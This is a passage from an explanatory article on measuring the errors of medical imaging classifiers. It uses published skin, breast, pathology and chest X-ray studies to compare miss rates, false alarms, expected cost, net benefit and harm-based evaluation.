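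Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2018 with this penalty and compared it with focal loss, a popular method that focuses training on images the network classifies poorly. These are their published results, with the benign misclassification rate calculated from their counts.

| | Focal loss | Risk-calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malignancies | 121 | 56 |
| Miss rate | 39.41% | 18.24% |
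| False alarms | 176 | 252 |
| Errors within a diagnostic group | 113 | 109 |
| Benign misclassification rate | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 76.1% |

After the new training, the classifier found 65 more of the 307 malignant lesions. The benign misclassification rate barely changed, because the 76 additional false alarms slightly outnumbered the 65 misses avoided. Accuracy fell by almost five points. Someone who saw only this rate and accuracy would conclude that the training had made the classifier worse.

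These error counts probably don't fit the accuracies because 176 and 252 include all the errors that crossed between benign and malignant, missed malignancies as well as false alarms. The totals would then be 176 + 113 = 289 errors and 252 + 109 = 361 errors. On the 1,512 images of the official test set, those totals give accuracies of 80.9% and 76.1%, the same as the published figures. It is unlikely that both would match by chance.

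If this is right, false alarms more than tripled, from 176 − 121 = 55 to 252 − 56 = 196, whereas Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report an increase of 43%. The share of benign lesions that set off a false alarm rose from 4.6% to 16.3%, and each additional cancer found came with about 2.2 additional false alarms instead of 1.2. The benign misclassification rate got clearly worse, falling from 39.1% to 30.2%, while the miss rate halved.

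Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call the extra work for doctors modest and its burden negligible compared with the harm of a missed cancer, but the corrected counts make "modest" harder to defend. They do acknowledge that frequent false alarms can lead to unnecessary biopsies and make doctors pay less attention to warnings, and they recommend using the method to select cases for expert review, not to make diagnoses on its own.

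### A very low miss rate can be a bad sign

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also tried other penalties. The table gives the number of misses among the 307 malignant lesions and the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the seven classes.

| Training method | False-alarm penalty | Missed-malignancy penalty | Missed malignancies | Miss rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | – | – | 121 | 39.41% | 0.692 |
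| Ordinary cross-entropy | – | – | 120 | 39.09% | 0.649 |
| More weight for rare classes | – | – | 79 | 25.73% | 0.633 |
| Risk-calibrated, equal penalties | 10 | 10 | 100 | 32.57% | 0.650 |
| Risk-calibrated, preferred | 5 | 20 | 56 | 18.24% | 0.595 |
| Risk-calibrated, misses only | 1 | 20 | 11 | 3.58% | 0.455 |

The last version missed only 11 cancers. But a false alarm carried no larger penalty than confusing two moles, so the easiest way to avoid the large penalty for missing a cancer was to predict cancer whenever an image was ambiguous. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates conclude from the collapse in its F1 score that it classified most lesions as malignant. If "most" means more than half of the 1,512 images, it misclassified at least 460 of the 1,205 benign lesions as cancer.

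A buyer who chose by miss rate alone would pick this version. To avoid this, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates suggest that developers set the penalty for missed malignancies according to how dangerous the disease is, then adjust the other penalty until false alarms on a separate set of images fall to a tolerable level.

The same caution applies to the results on the other datasets. Each pair of figures below gives focal loss first and the preferred risk-calibrated penalties second.

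| Images | Network | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | ResNet-50 | 0.00% → 0.00% | 99.5% → 99.3% |
| Brain scans | ViT-B16 | 0.20% → 0.10% | 99.0% → 98.6% |
| Breast tissue | ResNet-50 | 2.95% → 2.36% | 53.8% → 56.0% |
| Breast tissue | ViT-B16 | 0.89% → 0.59% | 54.8% → 47.8% |
| Prostate tissue | ResNet-50 | 9.07% → 6.23% | 63.6% → 69.3% |
| Prostate tissue | ViT-B16 | 10.69% → 0.81% | 71.1% → 57.8% |
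| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 39.41% → 18.24% | 80.9% → 76.1% |
| Skin lesions | ViT-B16 | 43.32% → 24.10% | 76.3% → 69.0% |

The miss rate fell in every comparison where it could fall, but accuracy also fell in six of the eight. The method improved accuracy on breast and prostate tissue only with ResNet-50, though Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe the improvement without that limit. ViT-B16, a newer transformer network, lost 7 points of accuracy on breast tissue and 13 on prostate tissue. The 13-point loss came in the same comparison as the paper's most impressive figure, a 92.4% reduction in fatal errors.

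The breast tissue result for ViT-B16 is especially doubtful. The network's macro F1 score over eight classes was 0.101. A program that gave every image the same answer, and was right 47.8% of the time, would score 0.081, so the network was close to giving a single answer. If that answer was a type of cancer, this would also explain its miss rate of 0.59%.

A network can miss fewer cancers by recognising them better or by predicting cancer more often, and we need the false-alarm rate to tell which has happened. Lowering the probability at which an ordinarily trained network predicts malignancy can also reduce its misses. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compared their method with four other ways of training, but not with this adjustment. A fairer test would set their network and the ordinarily trained one to the same false-alarm rate and compare their misses.

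### Different models make different errors

The balance between misses and false alarms varies a lot among AI assistants for pathology. *DALPHIN* tested PathChat+, a model built for pathology, and two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 300 cases from six institutions in six countries. One question, which applied to 224 of the cases, asked whether a tumour was benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant. The published percentages fit totals of 56 benign and 158 malignant tumours, and the counts in brackets are calculated from those totals.

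| Assistant | Benign predicted as malignant | Malignant predicted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| PathChat+ | 16.1% (9) | 10.8% (17) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% (11) | 8.9% (14) |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% (6) | 33.5% (53) |

Gemini also tended to raise false alarms, and GPT-5 to miss tumours, when the question was only whether the tissue contained a tumour. Gemini detected tumours about as reliably as expert pathologists but raised more false alarms than pathologists in training. GPT-5 missed more tumours than the trainees did.

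A paper should give both the error rates and the counts behind them, because the two can give different impressions. PathChat+ was more likely to misclassify a benign tumour than a malignant one, yet it missed 17 cancers and raised only nine false alarms, because the test contained almost three times as many malignant tumours as benign ones. In a clinic that sees mostly benign tumours, false alarms would outnumber missed cancers.

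On the 78 tumours that human pathologists also assessed, the pathologists' errors more often involved choosing "in situ" or "uncertain" than confusing benign and malignant. All three assistants confused benign and malignant more often than the pathologists did, and PathChat+ never used either intermediate label.

Whether this gives the pathologists a higher benign misclassification rate depends on the severity matrix. Predicting "uncertain" for a cancer may do little harm if the hospital orders more tests for every "uncertain" tumour, but the error could be serious if it only schedules a check-up in a year. The test provides little evidence about the reverse mistake, because only 10 of the 224 tumours were truly uncertain or in situ.

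### A new prompt can change the errors

For models that take written instructions, changing the prompt can shift the balance without retraining. The breast ultrasound study tested CLEF and its smaller version, CLEF-Flash, which read an image and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer. The minimal prompt only listed the possible diagnoses, the task prompt explained them, and the clinical prompt added signs to look for, such as an irregular shape or an unclear margin.

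The table shows results on Dataset B, which has 54 malignant and 109 benign images. The counts for the task prompt follow from the published accuracy and balanced accuracy.

| Model | Prompt | Missed malignancies | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF | Minimal | 16 | 32 | 70.55% |
| CLEF | Task | 14 | 43 | 65.03% |
| CLEF | Clinical | 5 | 52 | 65.03% |
| CLEF-Flash | Minimal | 15 | 28 | 73.62% |
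| CLEF-Flash | Task | 14 | 30 | 73.01% |
| CLEF-Flash | Clinical | 10 | 31 | 74.85% |

For CLEF, replacing the minimal prompt with the clinical one cut missed malignancies from 16 to 5 and raised false alarms from 32 to 52. Accuracy dropped by more than five percentage points. The benign misclassification rate was 0% with both prompts, as it always is with two classes.

CLEF made 57 errors with the task prompt and 57 with the clinical prompt, so its accuracy was the same with both. Its benign misclassification rate was also the same, but it missed 14 cancers with one prompt and five with the other.

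The study's second collection, BUSI, contains 133 normal, 437 benign and 210 malignant images. Because it has a third class for normal images, we can calculate a more informative rate. We can work out how many errors of each type CLEF-Flash made from its published precision and F1 scores.

| CLEF-Flash on BUSI | Minimal prompt | Clinical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.56% | 66.28% |
| Confusions between normal and benign | 31 | 40 |
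| False alarms | 253 | 205 |
| Missed malignancies | 8 | 18 |
| Benign misclassification rate | 10.6% | 15.2% |

Here the clinical prompt improved accuracy. It also improved the benign misclassification rate, if confusing normal tissue with a benign lesion counts as harmless. But missed cancers rose from 8 to 18. The same prompt had reduced the same model's missed cancers on Dataset B, so a hospital can't assume that a prompt tested elsewhere will have the same effect on its own images.

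These numbers are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals and did not account for several images coming from one patient, so the ten additional misses on BUSI could partly be chance. The shift in CLEF's errors on Dataset B is more convincing because the clinical prompt also pushed the model towards predicting cancer on BUS-BRA.

### Why accuracy and the rate can both mislead

Put side by side, four of the changes have something in common. The row for risk-calibrated training uses the corrected counts.

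| Change | Accuracy | Benign misclassification rate | Missed malignancies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted error correction, skin | 79.2% → 83.5% | 29.9% → 42.0% | 67 → 70 | 153 → 75 |
| Risk-calibrated training, skin | 80.9% → 76.1% | 39.1% → 30.2% | 121 → 56 | 55 → 196 |
| Clinical prompt, CLEF, Dataset B | 70.6% → 65.0% | 0% → 0% | 16 → 5 | 32 → 52 |
| Clinical prompt, CLEF-Flash, BUSI | 62.6% → 66.3% | 10.6% → 15.2% | 8 → 18 | 253 → 205 |

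Accuracy and the number of missed malignancies moved in the same direction in all four comparisons, rising in two and falling in two. The benign misclassification rate also moved in that direction in three of them and stayed at zero in the other. The three additional misses after error correction could easily be due to chance, but the other changes are larger.

This is because benign images outnumbered malignant ones by at least two to one in all these tests. When a program predicts cancer more often, it finds some additional cancers but usually raises even more false alarms. On skin lesions, risk-calibrated training removed 65 misses and added 141 false alarms. The total number of harmful errors rose, so accuracy and the benign misclassification rate both fell.

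Four comparisons don't establish a general rule, and the effect could reverse on a test set with mostly malignant images. But most screening programmes test far more healthy people than sick ones. In that setting, a rise in both measures may well mean fewer false alarms and more missed cancers.

### What to report

A paper that uses the benign misclassification rate should include:

- **The full confusion matrix**, with the true and predicted classes labelled. It would have settled at once whether the 176 errors in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* were all false alarms.
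- **The severity matrix**, including any pairs that the clinicians disagreed about.
- **Accuracy**, with the number of images and the number of patients.
- **The benign misclassification rate**, written as a fraction as well as a percentage, such as 94/314 = 29.9%.
- **The miss rate and the false-alarm rate**, also with their counts.
- **The same results for each hospital and each important group of patients.**

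Every rate needs a confidence interval. Reinke and colleagues note that papers often leave these out.

The fraction matters because the name "benign misclassification rate" has no settled formula. Without the fraction, one name can come to refer to two measures, as Reinke and colleagues describe. In 2018, a well-known competition on finding cells in images used the name of an established measure, "mean average precision", for a different calculation, and influential papers then copied the new usage.

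Existing reporting guidelines support much of this list. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease, requires performance estimates with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups". Researchers could meet that requirement by reporting only sensitivity and specificity, so they would have to choose to add a severity matrix and a benign misclassification rate. Guidelines for clinical trials of AI also call for an error analysis, and a table of errors sorted by severity would be a good way to provide one.

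*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, listed by the EQUATOR Network, has been available since September 2025. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains why it was needed. Much of the evidence for diagnostic programs had been published without AI-specific guidance, which made it hard to judge the quality of studies or compare their results. Researchers should complete the STARD-AI checklist and report the severity matrix and error counts beside their main accuracy results.

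### Results by hospital and patient group

Reporting results separately for each group can reveal changes that might cancel out in an average over all patients. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the model's performance for patients with darker skin but worsened it for patients with lighter skin.

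Hospitals can differ in the same way, for example because they use different scanners, and Reinke and colleagues warn against simply pooling their images.

Small samples are a serious obstacle to comparing results between demographic groups. A review of commercial AI products for radiology, described by Osaka Metropolitan University, found that reporting results by demographic group has not become more common. For programs that detect tuberculosis, 67% of the datasets were at risk of being too small to compare results for men and women.

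Estimating the benign misclassification rate requires even larger groups. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on a group of 200 patients with one image each. It makes 20 errors, and if 10 of them are harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 30% to 70%. The study should still publish the group's counts, because other researchers can combine them with counts from elsewhere if everyone used the same severity matrix.

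## Weighing errors by their cost

The benign misclassification rate treats all harmful errors alike, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a false alarm. The main alternative is expected cost, which assigns a cost to each kind of error and averages the costs over all images. Deciding what those costs should be is difficult.

### Calculating expected cost

To calculate expected cost, we replace the yes-or-no entries of the severity matrix with numbers. Let c(i, j) be the cost of predicting class j when the true class is i, with a cost of 0 for correct predictions. If n(i, j) is the number of such predictions and N is the number of images, then

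expected cost = Σ c(i, j) × n(i, j) ÷ N.

The costs have no natural unit, so it is convenient to give a false alarm a cost of 1 and express other costs relative to it. Suppose that missing a melanoma costs 20 and confusing a mole with a keratosis costs nothing. Classifier A, which misses 10 melanomas and raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 images, has an expected cost per image of (10 × 20 + 10 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.21. Classifier B, with 50 misses and 30 false alarms, has an expected cost of 1.03.

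If every harmful error costs 1 and every harmless error costs 0, the expected cost is the share of images with a harmful error, which is 2% for A and 8% for B. Multiplying (1 − accuracy) by (1 − benign misclassification rate) gives this expected cost.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues for expected cost over most other measures of a classifier's final answers, partly because it lets developers replace the test set's mix of diseases with the mix they expect in practice. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, recommends expected cost for tasks with several classes when some confusions are worse than others.

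An expected cost of 1.03 is easier to interpret when compared with the lowest cost achievable by giving every image the same answer. On the invented test set, always answering "melanoma" raises 800 false alarms and costs 0.80 per image, while always answering "mole" misses 200 melanomas and costs 4.00. Classifier A's expected cost is about a quarter of the lower figure, but B's is 29% above it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic would do better to treat every lesion as a melanoma than to rely on B, even though B is 90% accurate.

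### Break-even cost ratios

We can often compare two classifiers without knowing the exact costs. If a false alarm has a cost of 1, a missed malignancy a cost of c and an error within a diagnostic group a cost of 0, the break-even ratio is the value of c at which both classifiers have the same total cost.

On skin images, the targeted error correction of Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates changed 153 false alarms and 67 missed malignancies to 75 and 70. It lowers the total cost if

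75 + 70c < 153 + 67c,

which simplifies to c < 26. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

Their risk-calibrated training made the opposite trade, raising false alarms from 176 to 252 and cutting missed malignancies from 121 to 56, by the published counts. It therefore lowers the cost if 65c > 76, or c > 1.2. With the corrected false-alarm counts from the previous section, 55 before and 196 after, the break-even value of c rises to 141 ÷ 65 = 2.2.

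The table shows the total cost of each network's errors at four values of c, using the corrected counts.

| Cost of a missed malignancy | Targeted correction, before → after | Risk-calibrated training, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 → 145 | 176 → 252 |
| 4 | 421 → 355 | 539 → 420 |
| 20 | 1,493 → 1,475 | 2,475 → 1,316 |
| 30 | 2,163 → 2,175 | 3,685 → 1,876 |

The correction reduces dangerous errors by 34.1%, but at c = 20 it reduces cost by only 1.2%. Its break-even ratio is very uncertain because it depends on only three additional misses. With six, the ratio would have been 13, and with none, the correction would have reduced cost at any value of c. The ratio for risk-calibrated training is more reliable because it is based on much larger changes.

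In *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, Pereira and Cordeiro (2026) use c = 20 for skin lesions, but they chose it as a representative value for serious diseases and say that the literature has no universally agreed ratio. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates prefer training penalties of 20 and 5, a ratio of 4, which they chose based on their experimental results. Neither ratio is an estimate of harm to patients. Both are between 2.2 and 26, so both methods would lower the cost at either ratio.

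The resulting networks still aren't good enough to use. If the test set has 307 malignant and 1,205 benign lesions, as the published figures imply, calling every lesion malignant would have a total cost of 1,205. At c = 20, all four networks in the table have a higher total cost than that.

The networks do badly at this ratio because they predict the most probable class, regardless of the costs. If a lesion has a probability p of being malignant, dismissing it has an expected cost of p × c and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected cost whenever p is above 1 ÷ (1 + c), which is 4.8% for c = 20. A network that flags a lesion only when cancer is the most probable diagnosis will dismiss many lesions that it should flag.

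### Net benefit

Doctors may find it easier to name the risk at which they would act than to say how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose a dermatologist would biopsy any lesion with at least a 5% chance of being malignant. Among 20 lesions with exactly that risk, we would expect one to be malignant and 19 to be benign. The dermatologist therefore considers one missed cancer as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies, so c = 19. For any threshold risk t, c = (1 − t) ÷ t.

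Net benefit uses the threshold to subtract false alarms from the cancers found:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Net benefit equals the share of cases that are malignant minus the expected cost divided by the cost ratio c, so net benefit and expected cost rank classifiers in the same order if they use the same c.

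The break-even ratios are easier to judge when converted to biopsy thresholds, meaning the lowest risk of cancer at which a doctor would biopsy. A ratio of 26 corresponds to a threshold of 3.7%, so targeted correction helps doctors whose threshold is higher than that. A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to about 32%, so risk-calibrated training helps doctors whose threshold is lower than that.

The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 lesions, again assuming 307 malignant lesions among the 1,512 test images. A value of 150 is as good as finding 150 cancers with no false alarms.

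| Policy | Act at 3% risk | Act at 5% risk | Act at 10% risk | Act at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy every lesion | 178 | 161 | 114 | 4 |
| Original network | 156 | 153 | 147 | 133 |
| Network with targeted correction | 155 | 154 | 151 | 144 |
| Network with risk-calibrated training | 162 | 159 | 152 | 134 |

Targeted correction does best for a doctor who acts at a 20% threshold, and the two improved networks are almost equal at 10%. For a doctor who acts at 5% or less, a biopsy for everyone is better than any of the networks. A full decision curve would be fairer to the networks because it would adjust their predictions to each threshold, but it requires the probabilities for every image.

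### Sending uncertain cases to a human

The calculations so far assume that the program must answer every time. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, the safety-aware ROC, that lets the program pass uncertain cases to a doctor. The method is named after the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate.

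The method applies to programs that give each patient a risk score between 0 and 1. Clinicians first set two targets: the share of "disease" answers that must be right and the share of "no disease" answers that must be right. The method then searches past cases for two cutoffs:

- The rule-in cutoff is the lowest score for which the cases at or above it meet the first target.
- The rule-out cutoff is the highest score for which the cases below it meet the second target.

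The program handles the cases beyond either cutoff on its own. Those between the cutoffs are in the "gray zone" and go to a doctor. Kim and colleagues measure the size of this zone with the formula

gray zone area = false-alarm rate at the rule-out cutoff × (1 − sensitivity at the rule-in cutoff).

The area is the share of healthy patients that the program can't rule out multiplied by the share of sick patients that it can't rule in. If it rules out 30% of healthy patients and rules in 60% of sick ones, the area is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. A smaller area means less work for doctors at the same level of reliability.

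Instead of setting targets, clinicians can give a value to each of five outcomes and let the method find the cutoffs with the highest total:

total utility = Σ (number of cases with the outcome × value of the outcome).

Expected utility averages the values of true positives, true negatives, false positives, false negatives and referrals to a doctor, weighted by how often each occurs. It is expected cost with the sign reversed, including a cost for human review. Suppose a missed cancer costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and a review costs 0.2 and always gives the right answer. For a patient with cancer risk p, ruling cancer out has an expected cost of 20p, and ruling it in has an expected cost of 1 − p. Review therefore has the lowest expected cost for risks between 1% and 80%.

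Kim and colleagues tested the method on two commercial programs for reading mammograms, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The test set had 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first program did better on the usual measure, area under the ROC curve (0.928 compared with 0.882). It also left fewer cases in the gray zone when the reliability targets were below 95%.

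The order reversed when the clinicians' target allowed no missed cancers among the cases ruled out. The second program could rule out 290 patients and the first only 167, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). Radiologists had wrongly flagged many of these low-risk cases as suspicious, so the program might also reduce unnecessary recalls.

These results need caution because, with a target of 100%, the rule-out cutoff is the lowest score of any cancer in the dataset, so one unusually hard case can move it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such cutoffs may be unstable. When they gave missed cancers an extreme penalty, the best policy ruled out nobody and sent every case to doctors except the most certain positives.

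The targets also depend on how common the disease is. If 95% of "disease" answers are right when 40% of patients have cancer, only about 22% will be right when 1% have it, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A screening clinic would need to set new cutoffs using data from its own patients. The method currently handles only two classes.

### When a lower cost hides a worse classifier

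Pereira and Cordeiro's study, posted in April 2026, shows how expected cost can mislead when read alone. They examined training images with wrong labels, which are common because doctors disagree about diagnoses. They used DermaMNIST and PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 bowel tissue patches, and merged each dataset's classes into benign and malignant. They flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels at random and tested the networks on images with the original labels.

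They calculated expected cost twice, first with misses and false alarms costing the same, then with a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm. The results below are for ordinary training on DermaMNIST, with costs calculated from the published counts for 2,005 test images.

| | Original labels | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malignancies | 114 | 59 |
| False alarms | 204 | 910 |
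| Expected cost, equal costs | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Expected cost, 20:1 | 1.24 | 1.04 |

With many wrong labels, the network made three times as many errors, but its expected cost at 20:1 fell because it had begun to call most images malignant. Pereira and Cordeiro conclude that readers must see the misses and false alarms behind any such score. The comparison with a constant answer would also have revealed the problem, because calling every image malignant has an expected cost of 0.80, which is lower than either network's.

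Pereira and Cordeiro also tried four methods for handling wrong labels, with and without a heavier training penalty for errors on malignant images. The best combination at 20:1 was the heavier penalty with UNICON, a method that selects training images evenly across classes. Its cost on DermaMNIST averaged 0.50 over the three levels of wrong labels, but it raised false alarms on about half of the benign lesions, which many clinics would find unacceptable.

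The 20:1 ratio has such extreme effects partly because cancer is common in these test sets. On PathMNIST, where 23% of the test patches are malignant, a network trained on the original labels missed 18% of malignant patches and raised false alarms on 1.9% of benign ones. Its expected cost was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for calling every patch malignant. If only 2% of the patches were malignant and the error rates stayed the same, the network's expected cost would be 0.09, well below the 0.40 for calling every patch benign. A cost ratio should therefore be applied to a realistic mix of patients.

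Falcao and Cordeiro, in *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, used the same datasets and cost ratios to study machine unlearning. Unlearning removes the influence of particular training images from a trained network, for example after a patient asks a hospital to delete their data. Retraining from scratch is the most reliable method but takes a lot of computation.

One shortcut is to give the unwanted images random wrong labels and briefly train the network on them. With only two classes, the wrong label for a malignant image is always "benign", so the network learns to miss cancers. SalUn does the same but changes only the parts of the network most relevant to those images. Falcao and Cordeiro's variant, SalUn-CRA, instead trains the network to give uncertain predictions for the malignant images it should forget.

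The table shows results on DermaMNIST after removing 20% of the training images. The costs come from the rounded sensitivities and specificities, so they are approximate.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost, equal costs | Cost, 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 77% | 83% | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Further training without the images | 71% | 87% | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| Random relabelling | 68% | 90% | 0.14 | 1.33 |
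| SalUn | 72% | 88% | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| SalUn-CRA | 78% | 85% | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Random relabelling is the best method when a missed cancer and a false alarm are weighted equally, and the worst when a missed cancer is weighted 20 times as heavily. It is preferable to full retraining only if a missed cancer is less than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

Falcao and Cordeiro warn that ordinary unlearning can make a diagnostic program less safe, but the effect is much weaker in their other test. In that test, which removed half the images, the error cost at a 20:1 weighting was about 1.12 for random relabelling and about 1.09 for full retraining. Both studies also used DermaMNIST's standard split, in which training and test lesions overlap.

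### Costs under European device rules

European regulation already includes the idea of weighing errors by their severity. The EU's Medical Device Regulation and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers must manage risk throughout a device's life, including development.

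Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, argue that accuracy alone can't meet these requirements because it ignores the severity of errors. Most of the recent papers they sampled on two-class medical classifiers didn't use a risk-based measure. In their scenarios, a tenfold change in the ratio between the costs of the two error types raised the overall risk by up to 196%. They also criticize recommendations from more than 70 imaging experts for mentioning expected cost and net benefit without explaining how to choose the weights.

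*Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) extends the method to more than two classes. Its example is an emergency department program that sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The paper rates the harm of each type of misclassification on a scale where each level is 10 times as severe as the one below.

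| True class | Predicts normal | Predicts pneumonia | Predicts tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tuberculosis | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Diagnosing a healthy person with pneumonia has a weight of 1 because the person may take unnecessary antibiotics. Calling a tuberculosis patient healthy has a weight of 1,000 because the disease can damage the lungs and spread to other people. Mistaking tuberculosis for pneumonia has a weight of only 100 because the patient at least receives treatment and follow-up.

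Wiggerthale and colleagues then multiplied each row by how common its class would be: about 90% normal, 10% pneumonia and 1% tuberculosis. Their final score runs from 0 for the most harmful possible classifier to 1 for a perfect one:

score = (maximum expected cost − expected cost) ÷ maximum expected cost.

Two of the networks, ResNet18 and ResNeXt50, had almost the same accuracy, 77.3% and 76.9%, but their cost-weighted scores differed more, at 0.853 and 0.777.

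A poor program can still score well, because the score compares each network with the worst possible one. By the published cost matrix, a program that always answered "pneumonia" would have an expected cost of 0.9 for normal X-rays and 1 for tuberculosis, a total of 1.9 out of a maximum of 29. It would score (29 − 1.9) ÷ 29 = 0.93, higher than any of the networks. The networks might do better if their training or predictions took the costs into account.

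### The argument over setting costs

Pereira and Cordeiro used only two classes, partly because with more classes "pairwise misclassification costs are often difficult to justify clinically". Falcao and Cordeiro also wanted to avoid a full cost matrix. With seven classes, clinicians would have to choose 42 numbers, and small differences between them could make the numbers look more precise than they are.

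Wiggerthale and colleagues accept that such ratings are partly subjective. They had no panel of experts, so they based their own ratings on published literature and plausible assumptions. But they argue that ignoring risks for lack of precise information could be worse. This is persuasive because a yes-or-no count also involves a value judgement. It treats all harmful errors as equally serious, though few doctors would say this of a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy.

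Clinicians can also test whether uncertainty about the costs affects which network ranks best. In the chest X-ray study, Wiggerthale and colleagues randomly changed every cost 1,000 times. Even when a typical change multiplied or divided a cost by about 2.7, ResNet18 remained the best network in 97.5% of the trials. But in a separate test that started from equal costs, raising the cost of calling a normal X-ray pneumonia and lowering the cost of missing pneumonia eventually moved ResNet18 from first place to last.

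For the skin results, suppose clinicians can't agree on m, the cost of confusing two malignant classes. Targeted correction reduced these confusions from 30 to 27, which changes its break-even ratio from 26 to 26 + m. If m is 1 or 2, the dispute hardly affects the decision. The cost of a missed malignancy matters much more, so the clinicians should focus on that.

The diagnostic groups can provide a first version of the cost matrix, with 0 for errors within a group, 1 for false alarms and a single value, c, for missed malignancies. Clinicians can then adjust the costs that are clearly wrong, such as the cost of predicting actinic keratosis when the lesion is a melanoma. Publishing the confusion matrix lets readers who disagree substitute their own costs.

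## Checking the rate against harm to patients

When clinicians mark an error as harmless in a severity matrix, they predict that patients will do as well with the wrong label as with the right one. Severity ratings can overstate or understate harm. In a study of colon biopsies, most patients whose disease a program missed would have come to no harm. Many errors in a study of brain and spine scans could have delayed urgent treatment, even though they didn't confuse a benign lesion with a malignant one.

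### How an error reaches a patient

Several steps separate a wrong prediction from an injured patient, and the harm can stop or grow at each one.

| Step | What can stop the harm | What can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The wrong label still leads to an appointment | The wrong label leads to discharge |
| Clinician | A doctor notices the mistake | A doctor trusts the program over their own judgement |
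| Further tests | A biopsy gives the right diagnosis | A false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy |
| Treatment | Both diagnoses call for the same care | The patient gets the wrong treatment, or gets it late |
| Outcome | The disease grows too slowly to matter | The disease advances during the delay |

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,230 skin lesions through most of these steps at a hospital department in north-west England. The department uses a program called DERM to sort urgent skin cancer referrals. In one case, DERM labelled an invasive melanoma as actinic keratosis, which is only precancerous. The group rule would count this error as harmless because both conditions are in the malignant group.

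At this hospital, the wrong label still got the patient an appointment. A dermatologist saw the lesion in person, and a biopsy revealed the melanoma. The study's data end there, so we don't know how the patient fared. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that another hospital might give suspected actinic keratosis a low priority. The same error could then delay the appointment long enough for the melanoma to reach a more dangerous stage.

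Dermatologists caught four other errors earlier. DERM labelled one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas as benign, and would have discharged the patients if it had worked alone. A dermatologist who checked the images remotely sent the patients to the clinic. NHS policy now allows such programs to work without this check. Four may be an undercount, because the study could find cancers only in lesions that someone biopsied, and the remote reviewers discharged 231 patients.

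DERM named the exact disease in 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. Its sensitivity was higher than theirs (95.3% compared with 88.5%) because its designers made it favour the more serious label in uncertain cases. Its specificity was 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. The study reports that DERM got the broad type of lesion right about half the time, but this figure can't replace group accuracy because it counts a prediction of melanoma for a harmless mole as the right type.

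A correct output can also offset a program's mistake on the same image. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, the program missed 38 opacities, which are pale areas that can indicate disease, but still flagged 25 of those X-rays as abnormal. A radiologist would therefore have had a reason to look at those 25 closely.

### Judging errors by their effect on care

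Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, argue that developers should examine how each error would affect a patient's diagnosis, management and prognosis. They searched for papers on how to assess the errors of AI tools in histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under a microscope, and found none that specifically discussed it. Most studies reported only measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which don't account for how harmful each error is.

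Evans and Snead propose adding two levels to those measures. At the pathological level, researchers record which disease the program missed or wrongly reported, along with details such as its size and location. At the clinical level, they record how the error would affect care, using either a scale of severity (none, mild, moderate or severe) or a list of consequences, such as a delayed diagnosis or a missed treatment.

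One example is a program that sorts colon biopsies into normal and abnormal. Suppose it calls two abnormal slides normal, one with adenocarcinoma, a common type of bowel cancer, and the other with mild chronic inflammation. Each miss lowers the program's sensitivity by the same amount, although the pathology is clearly different. The first patient may go without cancer treatment, while the second may have needed no treatment anyway.

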